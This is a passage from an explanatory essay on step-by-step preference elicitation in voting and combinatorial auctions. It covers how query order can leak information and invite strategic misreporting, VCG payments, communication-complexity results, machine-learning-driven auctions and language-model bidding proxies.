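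The possible savings are larger when the rule needs full rankings. Under the *Borda rule* with ten candidates, each voter's first choice gets ten points, the second gets nine, and so on down to one, and the highest total wins. Ranking every candidate can be a heavy burden on voters (Lu and Boutilier, 2020, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*). The chair can instead ask voters to compare two candidates at a time and stop once the remaining answers can't change the winner. According to *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019), practical methods of choosing the comparisons have cut the information needed by more than half.

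The number of voters the chair must question depends on whom the chair asks first. In the nine-person vote, the chair needs five answers if the winner's five supporters go first, but all nine if the four opponents do. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the smallest set of ballots that decides the result is NP-complete for the Borda rule and several others, even if the chair can predict every vote, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Under the single transferable vote, where the weakest candidate drops out each round and those ballots pass to their next choice, even determining whether the chair can stop yet is NP-complete. Both problems can be solved quickly under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins.

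### What voters can do with a sealed ballot

Voters can have reasons to lie even if they all vote at once. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, give the example of three friends choosing one flavour of ice cream by plurality vote, with vanilla winning ties. Alice votes for chocolate and Bob for vanilla. Charlie likes strawberry best, then chocolate, then vanilla. An honest vote for strawberry makes a three-way tie, which vanilla wins, so Charlie does better by voting for chocolate.

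The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem. As Conitzer and Walsh state it in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, any rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates without using chance, and that allows voters to hold any ranking, has at least one of these defects:

- One fixed voter's favourite always wins.
- Some candidate can never win, whatever the votes.
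- In some situations, a voter gains by misreporting their preferences.

Gibbard (1973) derived the result in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* from a more general theorem about *game forms*, which are rules that turn people's actions into outcomes. A tree of questions is a game form, so unless it makes one person a dictator or allows only two outcomes, it can't give every voter a dominant strategy for every set of preferences they might have.

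If voters may hold any ranking, truthful sealed ballots can't be an ex post equilibrium either. The others' honest ballots could be any ballots, so honesty would have to be a voter's best response to all of them, which is the same requirement as dominance. A chair who wants honest votes usually has to settle for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which easily breaks down when voters learn something new.

One exception is when the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. The committee can then adopt the median favourite, and nobody gains by lying. But Conitzer and Walsh note that an organiser can't make preferences fit this pattern, and that rejecting ballots that don't fit it just forces some voters to lie. Choosing at random can also remove the incentive to lie. For example, the organiser can draw one voter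 and adopt that person's favourite, which ignores all the other voters, or draw two candidates and hold a majority vote between them, which ignores all the other candidates.

### Asking for whole ballots in turn

Conitzer and Sandholm first consider a chair who asks one voter at a time for a complete ballot. Their example uses *approval voting*, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, the candidate with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each voter values each candidate between 0 and 1, and an honest ballot approves every candidate the voter values at ½ or more. Three voters, here called Ivy, Jack and Kim, choose among three candidates, a, b and c.

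- Ivy approves only a or only c, with even odds.
- Jack approves only c or both b and c, with even odds.
- Kim values a at 1, b at ¼ and c at 0, and so honestly approves only a.

Kim could also approve b, which changes the result only if Jack approves b. If Ivy has approved c, Kim's extra approval turns a win for c into a tie between b and c, worth 1/8 to Kim instead of 0. If Ivy has approved a, it turns a win for a into a tie between a and b, worth 5/8 instead of 1. With a sealed ballot, Kim doesn't know which of the two Ivy approved. Adding b is then worth 3/8 on average, while voting honestly is worth 1/2, so Kim votes honestly.

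The fastest procedure starts with Ivy. If Ivy approves a, the chair asks Kim next, and Kim's approval of a settles the election. If Ivy approves c, the chair asks Jack next, and needs to ask Kim only if Jack also approves b. This takes 2¼ ballots on average instead of three. But if Kim is asked third and knows it, Kim can infer that c is about to win, and so approves b as well. The total value of the outcome to the three voters then falls from 2 to 1⅝, and most of the loss is Ivy's.

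Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if voters learn only that the chair is asking them, the Bayes–Nash equilibria are the same as with sealed ballots. Kim can infer from being asked that Ivy and Jack did not both approve only c, because the chair would not have needed Kim's ballot if they had. But Kim's vote would have made no difference in that case, so Kim would have ignored that possibility when casting a sealed ballot too.

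Hiding how many people the chair has already asked is hard, because even the timing of a question is a clue. Conitzer and Sandholm leave how to do this as an open problem.

### Asking about one candidate at a time

A chair who asks voters for parts of their ballots can reveal information by the choice of questions. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with only two voters, again called Ivy and Jack but with new preferences. Ivy is equally likely to approve b and c or a and b. Jack values a at 1, b at ¾ and c at 0, so an honest Jack approves a and b. The table gives the value of the result to Jack.

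| Ivy approves | Jack approves a and b | Jack approves only a |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | b wins: 3/4 | three-way tie: 7/12 |
| a and b | a and b tie: 7/8 | a wins: 1 |
| Average | 13/16 | 19/24 |

With a sealed ballot, Jack does slightly better by being honest, since 13/16 is about 0.81 and 19/24 about 0.79. (The paper gives the first figure as 19/16, a misprint, since no result is worth more than 1 to Jack.)

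Now suppose the chair asks whether a voter approves of a particular candidate, and wants to ask as few questions as possible. The chair first asks Ivy about candidate a.

- If Ivy says no, the chair asks Ivy about b, Jack about b and Jack about c. Then b has won, after four questions.
- If Ivy says yes, the chair asks Jack about a, Ivy about b, Jack about b and Ivy about c. Then a and b have tied, after five questions.

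Two full ballots would take six questions. But if Jack knows the procedure, the first question to Jack reveals Ivy's type, even though the chair hasn't published anything or told Jack what Ivy said. If that question is about b, Ivy approves b and c, and Jack does best to be honest. If it is about a, Ivy approves a and b, and Jack can get 1 by denying any approval of b, compared with 7/8 for telling the truth.

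This counts as a lie only under the rule that honest voters approve everything worth at least ½. Jack does prefer a to b, and many people would consider approving only a to be a legitimate use of approval voting. Whether or not it is a lie, Conitzer and Sandholm object that voters whom the chair asks later can adapt to earlier answers, which gives their preferences more weight. Here Jack can respond to Ivy's type, while Ivy must answer before learning anything new about Jack.

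### A fixed order of questions for each voter

Conitzer and Sandholm's remedy is a *nondivulging* procedure, in which the next question to a voter depends only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other voters' answers may determine whether the next question comes, but not what it is.

Under this restriction, a voter can work out the first question before the session, decide on an answer, work out which question would follow, and so on. The resulting list of answers amounts to one sealed ballot. Since voters have the same plans available as with sealed ballots, and the plans lead to the same winners, the Bayes–Nash equilibria are the same. The guarantee covers only what voters might learn from the questions and their order, so it fails if they can also see interim results or draw conclusions from the timing.

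In the two-voter example, the chair can always question Jack about b first, then c, then a. The chair asks Ivy about a and b, asks Jack about b and c, and then asks Jack about a only if Ivy approved a. If the chair asks that last question, Jack can tell that Ivy approves a and b, but he has already answered about b. Honesty is an equilibrium again, and the procedure still takes four questions without the last one and five with it.

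Conitzer and Sandholm say that the remedy can reduce efficiency but give no figure. It is easy to construct a case where the loss is large. Suppose an approval vote has ten candidates and one voter left to question, with two candidates tied for first place and the rest out of reach. An unrestricted chair asks about those two and stops. A chair who must follow a fixed order has to continue until both have come up, which takes 7⅓ questions on average if any two candidates are equally likely to be the tied pair. But the questions that save the most effort also tend to reveal the most. Here, the unrestricted chair's two questions would tell the last voter exactly which candidates were tied, and therefore that approving only the preferred one would help.

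### Publishing the list of candidates who can still win

Naamani-Dery and colleagues study a procedure that reveals interim results. A voting centre using the Borda rule asks one voter at a time to compare two candidates. Before each answer, it shows that voter the *possible winners*, the candidates who could still win under some set of remaining answers. It deduces what it can from earlier answers, so a voter who has put x above y and y above z never has to compare x with z. Voters can't take answers back, and the centre would detect any contradiction. Questioning ends when only one possible winner is left.

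Voters in this model lie only if, given the published list, the lie could lead to a better winner and could not lead to a worse one. They also change their pretended ranking as little as possible, which leaves them more freedom later.

The 2015 conference version of *Lie on the Fly* gives an example of such a lie. Suppose a voter's true ranking is x, y, z, w, only y and z are still on the list of possible winners, and the centre asks the voter to compare x with y. An honest ballot gives y three points and z two, a lead of one. If the voter claims to prefer y to x, the ranking becomes y, x, z, w, which gives y four points and z two. The lie doubles y's lead without hurting x's chances, since x could not win anyway.

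Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that a cautious voter who lies always keeps the possible winners in their true order but moves hopeless candidates in between them, so that some gap grows and none shrinks. A cautious voter therefore always tells the truth when asked to compare two possible winners. The authors call such questions *safe*, and they call a centre *careful* if it asks only safe questions while any remain.

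They simulated the procedure using rankings that real people had given in four surveys: 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, 30 rankings of eleven T-shirts, and two sets of about 150 rankings of seven or eight courses. Each simulated election drew between 4 and 100 voters from one of these sets. The centre chose its questions either at random or by a method that always involves the current leader, and each method also had a careful version. For every setting, the researchers ran 800 elections, 40 on each of 20 groups of voters.

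The simulated voters lied at every cautious opportunity, but there were few. On average they lied on 0.3% of questions in three of the data sets and 0.5% in the fourth. The highest rate was 1.14%, with four voters, seven courses and random questions. Random questions without any care also did the most damage to results, changing the winner in 9% of the sushi elections, 11% and 13% of the course elections, and 16% of the T-shirt elections.

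Careful questioning reduced lying most when the questions were otherwise random, and it made a changed winner significantly less likely. The leader-based method benefited less, because few questions were both safe and suited to it. The authors say that care requires extra questions, but their comparisons support this only in part. With random questions, the careful version needed fewer questions than the ordinary one in three of the four data sets, and with the leader-based method the difference was not significant. The clearer trade-off is between careful random questions, which allow the fewest lies, and the leader-based method, which finds a winner faster.

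### How safe is "quite safe"?

Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that publishing the list is "quite safe from a manipulation perspective". The rate of lying per question supports this conclusion, but a committee cares more about how often it elects the wrong person. The procedure stops only when the winner is certain, so it always finds the true Borda winner if nobody lies. Any other winner is therefore the result of lying. Under the worst policy, lying changed the winner in between one in eleven and one in six elections.

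A tiny rate of lying per question can have this effect because elections involve many questions. Sorting ten candidates by pairwise comparison takes about 22 questions per voter, so 20 voters would need about 440 for complete rankings. If the centre can stop after half of these, a lying rate of 0.3% still produces about two lies for every three elections, and one lie may be enough to change the result of a close election.

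The low rate also results partly from the model's design. At the start every candidate is a possible winner, and cautious voters can't begin to lie until some candidates can no longer win. By then the centre has already collected many honest answers.

A bigger concern is the kind of lie that the model rules out. Suppose p, q and r can all still win, and a voter values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. Asked to compare p and q, the voter could falsely choose q to help it beat r. Suppose also that when this lie changes the winner, it replaces r with q 50% of the time, p with q 40% of the time, and p with r 10% of the time. In those cases, the voter gains 0.4 − 0.08 − 0.1 = 0.22 on average. A cautious voter never tells this lie, because it might produce a worse winner. Yet it is much like Charlie's vote for chocolate, the most familiar kind of strategic vote, and the voter tells it in answer to a "safe"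 question.

Recent work still often uses the cautious test. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) traces it to a 2011 paper by Conitzer and others, and *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) applies a similar test to manipulators who know some of the other ballots and want to be safe whatever the rest contain. In *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, Surugue and Destercke (2026) also consider less cautious voters. Their voters see an uncertain poll before a plurality vote and may judge a change of vote by its worst expected result, by its average result, or by a mixture of the worst with either the average or the best. If voters know which scores are possible but have no idea how likely each one is, judging by the worst expected result is the same as the cautious test. The voter in the example would lie if she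 judged by the average. The model is theoretical and doesn't show which rule real voters follow.

Other assumptions in the 2019 study could make it overstate or understate strategic voting. Real voters might miss opportunities that the simulated ones always took, or refuse to lie on principle. But the simulated voters also thought only one step ahead and assumed that everyone else was honest, so they never tried to influence later voters by changing the list. Naamani-Dery and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that people rarely reason far about one another's reasoning.

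I would accept "quite safe" for a large, low-stakes poll with careful questions, but not for a hiring committee, which is one of the paper's examples. With random questions, lying became more common as the number of voters fell below 20, and hiring committees are usually smaller than that. Their members also know each other well enough to guess who has a real chance of being hired, and this makes riskier lies more attractive.

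Withholding the list of possible winners would help, but it is hard to combine with choosing questions carefully. If voters know that the centre prefers to ask about two possible winners, they can infer from each question two names that are probably on the list. A nondivulging centre would avoid this by fixing the order of each voter's questions, but then it couldn't choose the safe questions as the list changed.

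### Letting voters change their votes

Under the procedures above, an answer is final. In *iterative voting*, everyone votes and sees the current totals. People may then change their votes, one person at a time, until nobody wants to. In the ice cream example, Charlie sees the three-way tie and switches to chocolate. Bob can't make vanilla win on his own, so the voting stops.

Iterative voting, in which people can keep changing their votes, doesn't always settle at a point where no one wants to change again. Kavner and Xia review results showing that plurality voting settles if voters start from honest votes and each change is the best available at that moment. Veto voting, in which each person votes against one candidate, also settles under these conditions. No other rule that gives a set number of points to each position in a ranking, including Borda, is certain to settle. *Iterative voting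 with partial preferences* (2024) extends the question to voters who can't rank every option. None of the rules it studies is certain to settle in general, although some do under additional conditions.

Where the voting settles, the result may be better or worse than the honest one. In the worst case under plurality, the loss in total satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of voters. Kavner and Xia found in earlier work that repeated revision improves the result on average if every ranking is equally likely. In their 2024 paper, they show that the average effect depends heavily on how likely each ranking is. They consider an election in which candidates 1 and 2 are equally popular and supporters of candidate 3 decide between them. The rankings 1-2-3 and 2-3-1 each have probability π, while 3-2-1 and 3-1-2 share the rest equally. If the number of voters is large and even, revision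 lowers average satisfaction when π is between 0.4 and 0.5 and raises it when π is between ⅓ and 0.4. If the number is large and odd, revision raises it across both ranges. These findings assume that voters end up at the worst stable result they could reach. Kavner and Xia report that experiments with human subjects have been inconclusive about whether revision helps.

Voters who respond to interim results also have to trust whoever announces them. *Manipulation of Opinion Polls to Influence Iterative Elections* (Baumeister, Selker and Wilczynski, 2020) studies a polling agency that may misreport the result of a first vote to make a particular candidate win or lose once voters have reacted. A dishonest voting centre in *Lie on the Fly* would have similar power. It could leave a strong candidate off the list of possible winners to persuade that candidate's supporters to rank someone else first,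 and they couldn't detect the deception from their own answers.

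## Auctions that ask bidders what packages are worth

An auctioneer can use payments to reward honest bids, whereas a committee chair has no way to reward honest votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order, but when outcomes include payments, everyone prefers to pay less. The right payments make honest sealed bidding a dominant strategy. However, the auctioneer may need to ask more questions to calculate those payments than to determine who should win.

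### Packages and two ways to ask about them

In a *combinatorial auction*, an auctioneer sells several items at once and bidders can bid on packages. This helps when an item's value to a bidder depends on what else they win. A mobile operator may have little use for a radio licence in one region without the licence for the neighbouring region, while a rival may want either licence but not both.

In large sales, bidders can't report a value for every package. Canada sold 98 radio licences in a 2014 auction that raised more than $5 billion. The licences could form 2⁹⁸ packages, or about 3 × 10²⁹. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2021) reports that each bidder could submit at most 500 bids and that several reached the limit. Good questions reduce the burden but can't always remove it. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that if bidders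 may have any values at all, guaranteeing the best allocation requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items in the worst case.

Auctioneers mostly use two kinds of question:

- A *value query* asks "what is this package worth to you?", and the bidder answers with a number.
- A *demand query* states a price for each item and asks "what would you buy at these prices?", and the bidder answers with a package.

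A value answer gives a precise figure for only one package, while a demand answer compares the chosen package with every other one but only puts limits on what any of them is worth. Demand questions also take more thought to answer. In laboratory experiments that Brero and colleagues cite, bidders tended to consider only a few packages they had chosen beforehand, and the auctions lost between 4% and 11% of the value they could have created.

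### What each winner pays

The standard payments for honest bidding are the *VCG payments*, after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. If a\* is the chosen allocation and a⁻ⁱ is the one that would be best without bidder i, then bidder i pays

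pᵢ = Σ vⱼ(a⁻ⁱ) − Σ vⱼ(a\*),

where both sums run over all the other bidders j, and vⱼ is bidder j's reported value for the package that the allocation gives them. With one item for sale, this is the second-price auction.

Suppose bidder 1 wants items A and B together and values the pair at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A, at 6, and bidder 3 wants only B, at 7. Bidders 2 and 3 win, because 6 + 7 is more than 10.

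| Winner | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 | 10 (bidder 1 gets both items) | 7 | 3 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 (bidder 1 gets both items) | 6 | 4 |

As in the second-price auction, any report above 3 wins at a price of 3, so bidder 2 can't gain by lying.

VCG payments have two well-known weaknesses. First, they may raise little money. Here the seller gets 7, although bidder 1 would have paid up to 10. Second, they are vulnerable to collusion. If bidders 2 and 3 both claim a value of 10, neither appears to reduce the value available to the others, so both pay 0.

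Many spectrum auctions deal with the first weakness by raising the payments just enough that no group of losers would have offered more. In the example, the nearest such payments are 4.50 for bidder 2 and 5.50 for bidder 3. But honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy. If bidder 2 claims that A is worth only 4, the same rule lowers bidder 2's payment to 3.50 and raises bidder 3's to 6.50.

### Knowing the winners before the payments

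Suppose an auctioneer selling items A and B knows which items each bidder wants, and has learned that the pair is worth 10 to bidder 1. The auctioneer asks bidder 2 whether A is worth at least 5, and bidder 3 whether B is worth at least 6. Both say yes. Since 5 + 6 is more than 10, bidders 2 and 3 must win, but the auctioneer doesn't yet know what they should pay. Bidder 2 owes 10 minus bidder 3's value for B, and that value could be anything from 6 upwards.

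If the auctioneer stopped there and assumed the lowest possible values, bidder 2 would pay 10 − 6 = 4. Bidder 2 could pay less by lying. If bidder 2 denies that A is worth 5, the auctioneer can't yet tell who should win, so it asks bidder 3 for an exact value, and bidder 3 answers 7. The auctioneer then asks bidder 2 whether A is worth more than 3. Bidder 2 says yes, wins, and pays 10 − 7 = 3. The lie saves bidder 2 money only because it makes the auctioneer ask bidder 3 another question, so always asking for both exact values removes the reason to lie.

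Wolfram Conen and Tuomas Sandholm, who proposed auctions with this kind of step-by-step questioning in 2001, used the same remedy more generally. The auctioneer keeps asking until the answers determine the VCG payments as well as the winners. Truthful answers are then an ex post equilibrium, by the rule Conitzer states for any mechanism that collects a sealed report in steps. Honesty is usually no longer a dominant strategy, just as it isn't in the second-price auction when bidders are questioned in turn.

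Demand queries can also identify the best allocation without determining what the winners should pay. At a price of 5.50 for each item, bidder 2 buys A, bidder 3 buys B, and bidder 1 buys nothing because the pair would cost 11. Each item has exactly one buyer, which proves that the allocation is the best possible, but neither winner should pay 5.50.

Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes showed that finding VCG payments amounts to finding *universal* prices, according to *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009). These prices match buyers to items in the full market and would still do so if any one bidder left. In the example, they have to differ between bidders: 10 to bidder 1 for the pair, 6 to bidder 2 for A, and 7 to bidder 3 for B. At 10, bidder 1 is equally happy to buy the pair or not, so it can step in if another bidder leaves. Each winner then gets a discount equal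 to the revenue the seller would lose without them. The discount is 13 − 10 = 3 for both winners, so bidder 2 pays 3 and bidder 3 pays 4. The universal prices here are the bidders' values, so to find them the auctioneer must learn everything about these packages that it would have learned from sealed reports.

### How much communication honesty can cost

Fadel and Segal asked how many more bits (yes-or-no answers) a mechanism needs when people are selfish than when they are honest. In their smallest example, two bidders compete for one object. Bidder 1's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and bidder 2's is anything from 0 to 5. If both are honest, three bits are enough. Bidder 1 uses two bits to state a value, and bidder 2 uses one to say who should get the object.

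No payments can make bidder 1 honest in this procedure. The auctioneer never learns bidder 2's value, so it can only charge bidder 1 a fixed price for winning. If that price is 2.50 or less, bidder 1 gains by claiming 4 when their value is 3 and bidder 2's is 3.50. If the price is higher, bidder 1 does better by claiming 1 and losing when their value is 2 and bidder 2's is 1.50. Five bits are enough to fix this, because bidder 2 can use three of them to say which of five ranges their value is in.

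Fadel and Segal show that if honest people need to communicate b bits to carry out a rule, selfish people never need more than 2ᵇ − 1, provided that some payments could make honesty in each person's interest. The limit holds because each person can instead submit a sealed report of their whole plan for the honest procedure. For a 20-bit procedure, the limit is about a million bits.

Auctions that maximise total value can use a method that needs much less communication. After choosing the allocation, the auctioneer asks each bidder for one more number, the value of their own package, and pays each bidder the sum of the others' values. Every bidder then wants the total value to be as high as possible. But in the example above, the auctioneer would pay 13 to bidder 1, 7 to bidder 2 and 6 to bidder 3, a total of 26 for giving away items worth 13. VCG payments recover this money by charging each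 bidder the total value the others could have achieved without them. Most of the extra questions are needed to work out that charge.

Fadel and Segal did not know whether the extra communication needed for ex post incentives could come close to the exponential limit. Two papers posted on the same day in December 2020 proved that it can. In the example by Rubinstein and colleagues, Bob's type is a string of n bits, and the outcome depends only on the bit that Alice's type selects. The prices that give Alice an incentive to be honest have to encode Bob's whole string. If the string is a million bits long, communicating a few dozen bits is enough to determine the outcome, but communicating the prices takes a number of bits proportional to the string's length.

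Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, found the same gap in a sale of identical units, where k bits of communication are enough to find the best allocation but finding the payments takes exponentially many. This doesn't contradict Fadel and Segal's low-communication method, because the amount of communication it needs depends on how many digits the values have, and these examples rely on extremely long numbers. Bidders who value things in whole dollars don't have this problem. Dobzinski and Ron also have an example with prices of manageable length, but it needs three bidders and an artificial rule for choosing the outcome.

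They show that random payments can avoid most of the extra work if bidders care only about averages. This works when a single private number determines all of a bidder's values, and in some broader cases. For bidder 2 in the running example, the auctioneer would draw a random number between 0 and 6 and check whether bidder 2 would still have won with that value for A. If so, bidder 2 pays nothing, and if not, bidder 2 pays 6. Bidder 2 needs a value above 3 to win, so the average payment is the correct 3, and the auctioneer needs only one extra check.

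An auctioneer who needs only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium can avoid extra questions if bidders' values are independent. Fadel and Segal prove this for every rule that some payments could make ex post truthful, including the rule that chooses the best allocation. The auctioneer charges the expected value of the exact payment, given the answers so far. Calculating this requires knowing how likely each value is, which VCG payments don't require.

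For other rules, even Bayes–Nash incentives can require exponentially more communication, because questions can leak information that helps people answer strategically. Suppose a manager wants one of 1,000 results, and an expert knows which of 1,000 actions leads to each. If the manager names the result and the expert names the action, they need about 20 bits. But an expert with private preferences among the actions will name a favourite instead. To get an honest answer, the manager has to conceal the goal while the expert describes nearly the whole list of which action leads to which result, and a complete list takes about 8,500 bits. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) shows that the increase in communication for Bayes–Nash incentives can be exponential even when everyone's values have few digits.

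### Letting a learning algorithm choose the questions

In a sale of 98 licences, no auctioneer can ask enough to guarantee the best allocation, so the ex post result above doesn't apply. Brero and colleagues designed an auction that keeps as much of the VCG logic as possible with a fixed number of value queries, such as 500 per bidder. It runs as follows:

1. The auctioneer asks each bidder to value some randomly chosen packages.
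2. A separate learning algorithm for each bidder uses the answers to predict that bidder's value for every other package. If A is worth 1 to a bidder and the pair is worth 10, for example, the simplest algorithm predicts 9 for B.
3. A computer finds the allocation with the highest predicted total, and the auctioneer asks each bidder to value the package they would get in it. Bidders who have already valued that package get a question about the next best one.
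4. The auctioneer repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up its questions.
5. It picks the best allocation that it can make from packages that bidders have valued, and charges VCG payments calculated from the same answers.

The predictions affect only which questions the auctioneer asks, and never enter the final allocation or the payments directly. A bidder can therefore gain from a lie only by changing the final set of answers. The bidder's payoff shows how this could happen:

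payoff of i = [vᵢ(a) + Σ v̂ⱼ(a)] − Σ v̂ⱼ(a⁻ⁱ)

Here a is the final allocation, vᵢ is bidder i's true value, and v̂ⱼ are the values the other bidders reported. The part in brackets is the total value of the final allocation, and the last term is the highest total the others could reach without bidder i. For bidder 2 in the running example, the payoff is 13 − 10 = 3.

A bidder cannot influence the last part when everyone submits complete sealed reports, but here it depends on what the auctioneer has asked the others. If the auctioneer never asks bidder 1 about the pair, the market without bidder 2 seems to be worth only 7, and bidder 2 pays 7 − 7 = 0. Bidder 2 would therefore like to steer the auctioneer away from that question.

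To prevent this, Brero and colleagues add questions from markets that each leave out one bidder. In every round, the computer removes each bidder in turn, predicts the best allocation among the rest from their answers alone, and asks them about it. With ten bidders, each bidder gets one question a round from the full market and nine from markets that leave out a rival. Bidder 2 can then affect the market without bidder 2 only indirectly, by changing the full-market questions that rivals get, since the rivals' answers affect the predictions about them. To do this safely, bidder 2 would have to know a great deal about the rivals' values and the software. The auctioneer makes this harder by hiding each bidder's questions from the others and shuffling their order. The added questions use up part of the question budget, but they also seem to raise revenue by revealing competition the seller would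 otherwise miss.

The bracketed part gives bidders a different motive to lie. In an example from Brero and colleagues, bidder 1 values A at 2, B at 1.1 and the pair at 2, while bidder 2 values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. After asking bidder 1 about B, the auctioneer can ask each bidder one more question. If bidder 1 truthfully says 1.1, their last question is about the pair, and they win B at a price of 1, gaining 0.1. If bidder 1 says 0.9 instead, their last question is about A. They then win A at a price of 1 and gain 1, as long as the auctioneer also asks bidder 2 about B.

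This lie raises the total value from 2.1 to 3, so the auctioneer would welcome the result. Brero and colleagues therefore let bidders achieve it honestly. Each bidder may volunteer values for a limited number of packages at the start, so bidder 1 could announce that A is worth 2. This works well for bidders who know at the outset which packages matter, but less well for those who discover only later what the auctioneer has overlooked.

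### Two assumptions and how well they hold

Brero and colleagues prove that truthful answers are an ex post equilibrium under two assumptions:

- If the other bidders are truthful, a bidder's answers don't affect the total value of the market without that bidder.
- If everyone is truthful, the auction finds the best allocation.

Under the first assumption, a bidder can gain only by raising the total value of the final allocation. Under the second, honest answers already maximize that value.

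The second assumption held in some simulations but not in the most realistic one. In a small simulated sale of 18 licences, the auction found the best allocation every time with 100 questions per bidder. In a simulation of 98 licences and ten bidders, modelled on large sales such as Canada's, it reached 96.4% of the maximum value with 500 questions, compared with 94.2% for the combinatorial clock auction, the rising-price format that Canada used. The 3.6% shortfall leaves bidders something to gain from lying. In the runs that Brero and colleagues used to study manipulation, total value averaged 9,863 when bidders were honest. If that was also about 96.4% of the maximum, it fell roughly 370 short. Under the first assumption, a bidder who steered the auction to the best allocation would keep all of the improvement. Few bidders could find the right lies, but 370 would be a large gain for any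 of them, since the average honest payoff was 1,859 for a national bidder, 14 for a regional one and 0.02 for a local one.

To test the first assumption, Brero and colleagues let one simulated bidder lie while the others were honest. They gave the liar information that no real bidder would have, including the highest total value possible for each package the liar might receive. The liar was honest about packages it might win and overstated the rest, by between 25% and 99% of the largest amount that would not change the allocation. The lies were meant to weaken competition in the market without the liar, and so lower the liar's payment.

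Lying didn't noticeably help. Across 50 simulated auctions, the national bidder's average payoff was between 1,838 and 1,883 when it lied, close to the 1,859 it earned when honest. The total value of the market without that bidder hardly changed either. The regional bidder averaged between 14.8 and 16.5 when it lied, compared with 14.1 when honest. None of the differences was statistically significant.

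The regional figures are less reassuring than the significance test makes them look. A 16% gain would matter to a real company, but with standard errors between 3 and 4.5, the test could easily have missed it. Much of that variation probably comes from differences between simulated auctions. Comparing honesty and lying within the same auction would have removed this source of variation, and Brero and colleagues did use such a paired test to compare the efficiency of different auction formats.

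The experiment also tests only one family of lies, all meant to affect the payment. It leaves out understating the value of a package the bidder might win, as in the example with 0.9, and several bidders lying together. Brero and colleagues acknowledge that lying together can work here, as it can with ordinary VCG payments.

### Starting with prices and finishing with values

Random value queries are a poor way to start an auction, because bidders have little interest in most random packages and find them hard to value. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, start with demand queries, which focus on packages that bidders want, and switch to value queries once the learning algorithm has a rough estimate of bidders' values. They prove that in some auctions, no set of demand queries with one price per item can secure much more than half of the possible value, even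 if bidders also state their true values for every package they asked for.

Switching to value queries can make the allocation worse, because a demand answer shows only that a package is worth at least its price. Suppose the auctioneer in the running example has asked only about prices of 2 per item. All three bidders would buy, so it knows that the pair is worth at least 4 to bidder 1, and that A and B are worth at least 2 each to bidders 2 and 3. It breaks the tie in favour of bidders 2 and 3. If it then asks bidder 1 to value the pair, the answer is 10, which is more than 2 + 2, so bidder 1 gets both items even though they are worth 13 in total to the other two. To prevent this, Soumalias and colleagues make the first value query a *bridge bid*, which asks bidders to value the packages they would win if the auction ended at that point. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 answer 6 and 7, and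 they keep the items. Without this question, average efficiency in the 98-licence simulation fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auction needed 20 more value queries to recover.

With 40 demand queries and 60 value queries, the hybrid auction found the best allocation in all 50 instances of two simulated domains and in 49 of 50 in a third, so the second of Brero and colleagues' assumptions is close to true in these domains. The assumption fails in the 98-licence simulation, which has the most realistic stakes. There the hybrid auction lost 4.8% of the possible value, although every rival lost more with a similar number of questions.

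Soumalias and colleagues adopt the rest of the incentive argument for the value queries. For the demand queries, they rely on activity rules, which limit what bidders may ask for later based on what they asked for earlier. They also prove that their software can detect a set of answers that fits no possible values. This check catches bidders whose answers contradict each other, but not a bidder who consistently answers as someone with different values would. Bidder 1's claim that B was worth 0.9 would therefore pass.

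Some ways to learn faster could weaken bidders' incentives to answer truthfully. In Brero and colleagues' auction, three out of four value queries come from markets that leave out a bidder, whose answers have no direct influence on the questions for that market. Soumalias and colleagues warn that this protection weakens if the algorithm pools data across bidders, because one bidder's answers then directly change the predictions about the others. They also suggest studying auctions like theirs with software bidders that learn strategies by trial and error. Such bidders might find profitable lies that a researcher would not think of.

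### Language models that bid on someone's behalf

Bidders might find it easier to describe what they want in ordinary language. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), each bidder talks to a *proxy*, a program that uses a large language model to turn the conversation into a list of package values. The auctioneer deals only with the proxies. It calculates an allocation and prices from their lists, checks whether each bidder is satisfied, and asks the proxies of dissatisfied bidders for new lists.

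The best of the proxies asks one open question at the start and guesses the values of packages it hasn't asked about. It reached 75% of the maximum value after two exchanges with each bidder, while an older learning method without a language model needed ten. A version that later switches to the older method finds the best allocation. The experiments involved six items and 27 bidders in groups of three. A language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated all the bidders, so the experiments don't show how well the proxies would understand people.

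Huang and colleagues assume that people would tell a proxy the truth, and leave the study of lying to future work. They argue that research on this kind of auction has traditionally started from honest bidders, and that governments often choose simple formats that don't guarantee honesty. They also suggest that conversation may discourage manipulation, because a profitable lie is hard even to define in free-form language.

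That last argument is weak for this auction, because the prices it calculates equal the values in each bidder's own list. If bidders had to pay those prices, bidder 2 in the running example would pay 6 for A after an honest conversation and gain nothing. Bidder 2 could instead tell the proxy that A is worth only 4, still win because 4 + 7 is more than 10, and gain 2. The proxy's guesses also enter the bids, whereas Brero and colleagues use predictions only to choose questions. Huang and colleagues reduce the guessed values by a quarter so that bidders don't overpay, but the reduction doesn't make honest answers more profitable.

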